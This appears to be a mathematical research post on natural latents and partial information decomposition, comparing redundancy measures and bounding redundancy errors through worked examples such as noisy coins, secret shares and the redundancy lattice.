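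I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(Λ;X₂) = U₁ + S

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(Λ;X₁) = U₂ + S

The left-hand sides are the two stochastic redundancy errors. Someone who knows X₂ can still learn from X₁ what only X₁ provides and what only the two together provide.

If both errors are at most ε, adding them gives U₁ + U₂ + 2S ≤ 2ε. As long as S is not negative, it follows that

R ≥ I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − 2ε.

All but at most 2ε bits of the information that the observables give about the latent is therefore redundant. Daniel C derived this bound and noted that it holds for every redundancy measure with non-negative parts. The factor of 2 is necessary. If X₁ and X₂ are independent, each with ε bits of entropy, and Λ is the pair (X₁, X₂), then both errors are ε and I(Λ;X₁,X₂) is 2ε, but the redundancy is zero under any measure that satisfies independent identity.

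Daniel C also concluded that I(Λ;X₁,X₂) exceeds I(Λ;X₁) by at most 2ε. The chain rule gives the tighter bound ε without any redundancy measure, because the difference is I(Λ;X₂|X₁), which is at most ε by assumption.

He wanted the bound to help answer whether a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one. Suppose some function Λ′ of the observables had entropy I(Λ;X₁,X₂) and the same mutual information with each observable as Λ. Its deterministic redundancy errors would then equal the stochastic redundancy errors of Λ, and its mediation error would equal that of Λ. But such a function need not exist. When Λ is the coin behind two clerks' independent records, Λ′ would need an entropy of 0.742 bits. The records have only four combinations, and the closest entropies a function of them can have are 0.680 and 0.860 bits.

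### Where the entropy of a latent goes

The four parts of a PID add up to I(Λ;X₁,X₂), so they leave out any noise in the latent. Including it gives a full account of the latent's entropy:

H(Λ) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S + H(Λ|X₁,X₂).

An observer who sees only X₁ lacks U₂, S and the noise, so H(Λ|X₁) is the sum of these three terms. The table divides five latents this way, using the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues for R. All values are in bits, and the last column is the deterministic redundancy error.

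| Latent | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Noise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block label and die roll | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Coin behind two clerks' records | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.258 | 0.469 |
| Secret, from two shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Original of the corrupted ten-bit copy | 9.979 | 0.021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Prize behind one of three doors | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

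The decomposition, unlike the error alone, shows why a latent fails the condition. The secret fails entirely because of synergy, and putting more shares into each observable fixes this. The coin fails partly because of synergy, since two matching records are stronger evidence than one. The prize's location fails because each report contains information that the other lacks. Omitting this private information from the latent would fix the failure, although for the doors only a constant would remain.

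### How far measures can disagree about a latent

The joint distribution fixes both redundancy errors, so a redundancy measure has only one number left to choose. Solving the equations for R gives

R = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(Λ;X₁|X₂) − I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + S.

If every part is non-negative, S lies between zero and the smaller of the two errors. Any two measures with non-negative parts therefore differ by at most the smaller error, which is at most ε.

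For the three doors, both errors are 0.667 bits, so R could be anywhere from 0.252 to 0.918 bits. I_min gives 0.585 bits, and the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues gives the minimum, 0.252 bits. For the original ten-bit string, one error is zero, so every measure with non-negative parts gives 9.979 bits. Such measures can differ greatly only for latents that fail the redundancy condition by a large amount.

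Mediation narrows the answer further. The first three terms on the right equal the co-information, which Banerjee and Griffith also write as I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|Λ). Hence

R = I(X₁;X₂) − mediation error + S.

For a natural latent with mediation error m and redundancy error ε, R therefore lies between I(X₁;X₂) − m and I(X₁;X₂) + ε. When both errors are small, every measure with non-negative parts gives a value of R that is roughly the mutual information of the observables.

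This also makes a long-running dispute about logic gates less important. Kolchinsky describes a distinction between source redundancy, which requires the sources to depend on each other, and mechanistic redundancy, which can occur even when they are independent. The redundancy in the AND gate is mechanistic, and its value ranges from zero to 0.561 bits depending on the measure. But the gate's output is a poor redund, because knowing either input still leaves 0.5 of the output's 0.811 bits of entropy. When the observables are independent and the parts are non-negative, redundancy about a latent cannot exceed ε, so there can be little mechanistic redundancy about a latent that nearly satisfies the condition.

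### Why the measures agree on exact redunds

When both errors are zero, redundancy measures whose decompositions have only non-negative parts give the same value. Banerjee and Griffith state that redundancy then equals I(Λ;X₁), I(Λ;X₂) and I(Λ;X₁,X₂), which are all the same. This result does not cover I∧ or Kolchinsky's I≺, which can have negative synergy, but a proof from Williams and Beer's axioms covers both.

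*Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness* (Griffith, Chong and colleagues, 2013) proposed a lower bound on redundancy together with I∧. If a variable Q is a function of every source, the redundancy about any target Y must be at least I(Q;Y). To see why, suppose first that Q is the only source. Redundancy is then I(Q;Y) by self-redundancy. Adding the sources X₁ and X₂ leaves it unchanged, because each determines Q. Removing Q cannot lower it, because adding a source never increases redundancy.

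Let Λ be an exact deterministic redund that serves as both Q and the target. Redundancy is then at least I(Λ;Λ), which is H(Λ), and at most I(Λ;X₁), which is also H(Λ) because X₁ determines Λ. Every measure that satisfies the three axioms therefore gives H(Λ). For the block label in the two-block table, I_min, I∧, I≺ and the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues all give 1 bit.

The proof also applies to exact stochastic redunds, with Q as the component label. For example, if Λ is the block label with a 10% chance of error, every such measure gives 0.531 bits.

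Some measures do not satisfy the rule that adding a source never increases redundancy. They still agree on exact redunds if they have a property that Liardi and colleagues call target equality, which means that adding the target to the sources does not change the redundancy. The proof can then remove Λ from the sources without using the rule.

For I∧, the agreement holds only when the redund is exact. Griffith and Ho (2014), in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, consider a fair bit and a copy of it that is wrong on 0.1% of draws. With the original bit as the target, the redundancy must be 0.99 bits for every part of the decomposition to be non-negative, but I∧ gives zero. This discontinuity matters for natural latents because most useful ones are only approximate.

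### Griffith's measure as a search over redunds

The redundancy condition tests whether a given latent is a redund, while a redundancy measure counts the bits of redundant information that the sources carry about a given target Y. The measure I∧ is the maximum of I(Q;Y) over all exact redunds Q over the sources. A constant is always an exact redund, but it has zero mutual information with Y, so it doesn't attain the maximum when some redund is informative about Y.

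The common part C always attains the maximum, so I∧ = I(C;Y), but a smaller redund can also attain it. Suppose the graph has three components and the target records only whether the first one occurred. A redund that merges the other two components gives as much information about the target as the full component label. A larger redund therefore scores higher only if the extra detail helps to predict the target.

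Griffith and colleagues also define a stricter version that treats the target as another observable. It equals the entropy of the common part of X₁, X₂ and Y. If the target is the block report that is wrong one time in ten, I∧ is 0.531 bits, but the stricter version is zero because nobody can recover any bit with certainty from the report.

When the target is the pair (X₁, X₂), the constraint in Griffith and Ho's relaxed measure becomes I(Q;X₂|X₁) = 0 and I(Q;X₁|X₂) = 0, which is exact stochastic redundancy. Banerjee and Griffith proved that the maximum is then still H(C), so allowing noisy redunds does not increase it.

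For a less detailed target, the relaxed constraint also allows variables that are not redunds, such as X₁ OR X₂ in the AND gate. As a latent over the two inputs, the OR has a stochastic redundancy error of 0.5 bits, because it equals X₁ when X₂ is 0.

### How much redundancy two observables hold

A researcher may want to know how much two observables have in common before choosing a latent. A natural target is then the pair itself, since it leaves nothing out. With this target, I∧, the relaxed measure and I≺ give the entropy of the common part, measures that satisfy the identity axiom give the mutual information, and I_min gives a third value.

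| Observables | Common part | Mutual information | I_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-block table | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same table with matching values more likely | 1 | 1.189 | 2 |
| Coin and its record | 0 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Ten-bit string and its corrupted copy | 0 | 9.98 | 10 |
| Two independent ten-bit strings | 0 | 0 | 10 |

I≺ belongs in the first group because it must be possible to simulate Q from either observable by adding noise. The conditional distribution of Q given (X₁, X₂) is therefore the same for any two pairs that share a value of X₁ or of X₂, so it is constant on each component of the graph.

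In these examples, I_min does not depend on the relationship between the observables. Learning that X₁ = x₁ multiplies the probability of the true pair by 1/P(x₁), whatever X₂ is. When all values of each observable are equally likely and both have the same number of values, I_min equals the entropy of one observable. It is 10 bits for two nearly identical strings and also for two unrelated ones, so its value for the corrupted copy is close to the mutual information only by coincidence.

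The gap between the first two columns is I(X₁;X₂|C), the mediation error of the component label. The two columns are therefore equal if and only if an exact natural latent exists, as in the first row. For the corrupted copy, the label is constant, so the gap is all 9.98 bits of mutual information.

The same gap appears as negative synergy. The pair mediates trivially between its own members, so the earlier equation reduces to R = I(X₁;X₂) + S. The identity axiom is therefore equivalent to requiring zero synergy about the pair. A measure with R = H(C) must instead have S = −I(X₁;X₂|C). For the three doors, where the common part C is a constant, this formula explains the −0.252 bits that I∧ and I≺ assign to synergy.

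The dispute over the identity axiom matters here because neither answer is always a good guide to natural latents. H(C) is the entropy of an actual variable, but a tiny change in the probabilities can reduce it to zero. The mutual information changes smoothly, but there may be no variable that contains exactly that information. Kleinman and colleagues cite Gács and Körner's observation that two variables generally cannot be split into a shared code and two private codes with the shared code containing all the mutual information and nothing else.

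An approximate natural latent, such as the original ten-bit string, comes close to providing such a code. The coin and its record also have positive mutual information, 0.531 bits, but every latent for them has a substantial error in at least one of the natural latent conditions. Reporting the 0.531 bits as redundancy therefore does not show that a latent can hold them.

### Strong and weak redundancy on the lattice

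With more than two observables, the redundancy lattice can classify latents as well as amounts of information. Daniel C proposed calling a latent a redund over a collection of groups if each group in the collection nearly determines it:

H(Λ|A) ≤ ε for every group A in the collection.

For three observables, strong redundancy corresponds to {1}{2}{3}, the lowest collection on the lattice. Weak redundancy corresponds to {12}{13}{23}. The highest collection, {123}, requires only that all the observables together determine the latent.

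A redund over one collection is also a redund over every collection above it. Each group in the higher collection contains some group from the lower one, and extra observables cannot increase the uncertainty about Λ, so the error never rises from a lower collection to a higher one. For the majority result of 1,000 coin flips with an unknown bias, the error falls from 0.81 bits for single flips to 0.001 bits for groups of 999.

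In the exact case, each latent that is a function of the observables has a single lowest position, which is the lowest collection of groups over which the latent is a redund. This collection consists of every group that determines the latent and contains no smaller group that also determines it. For the secret with three shares, these groups are the three pairs, so the position is {12}{13}{23}.

Daniel C suggested applying the lattice to agents who receive different but overlapping observations. Each agent's observations form a group, and a latent is available to all the agents if it is a redund over those groups. The lattice then shows which latents a particular set of agents could share, and mediation determines which predictions those latents account for.

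The earlier proof of agreement also works for groups, with each group treated as one source. If the secret is the target, every measure that satisfies the three axioms gives 2.32 bits for {12}{13}{23}. Every collection below it contains a single share, which gives no information about the secret, so all 2.32 bits belong to {12}{13}{23} itself. Rauh's requirement for secret-sharing schemes, which Liardi and colleagues call the combined secret sharing property, therefore follows from the axioms when there is only one secret. It adds a restriction when the target combines several secrets.

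The contradiction for three bits tied by parity does not arise for latents. Suppose X₃ is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂. The lowest position of X₁ as a latent is {1}{23}, because X₁ alone determines it, and so do X₂ and X₃ together. Likewise, the lowest positions of X₂ and X₃ are {2}{13} and {3}{12}. Each latent has 1 bit of entropy and all three together have only 2, which is consistent because the redundancy condition applies to each latent separately and does not require their entropies to add up.

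The failure of the chain rule for redundancy does not affect the redundancy condition either, because conditional entropy obeys a chain rule. The error of a combined latent therefore does not depend on the order in which its components are added. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent bits and let Z be their exclusive-or. Each observable leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the combined latent (X₁, Z), whether X₁ or Z is added first.
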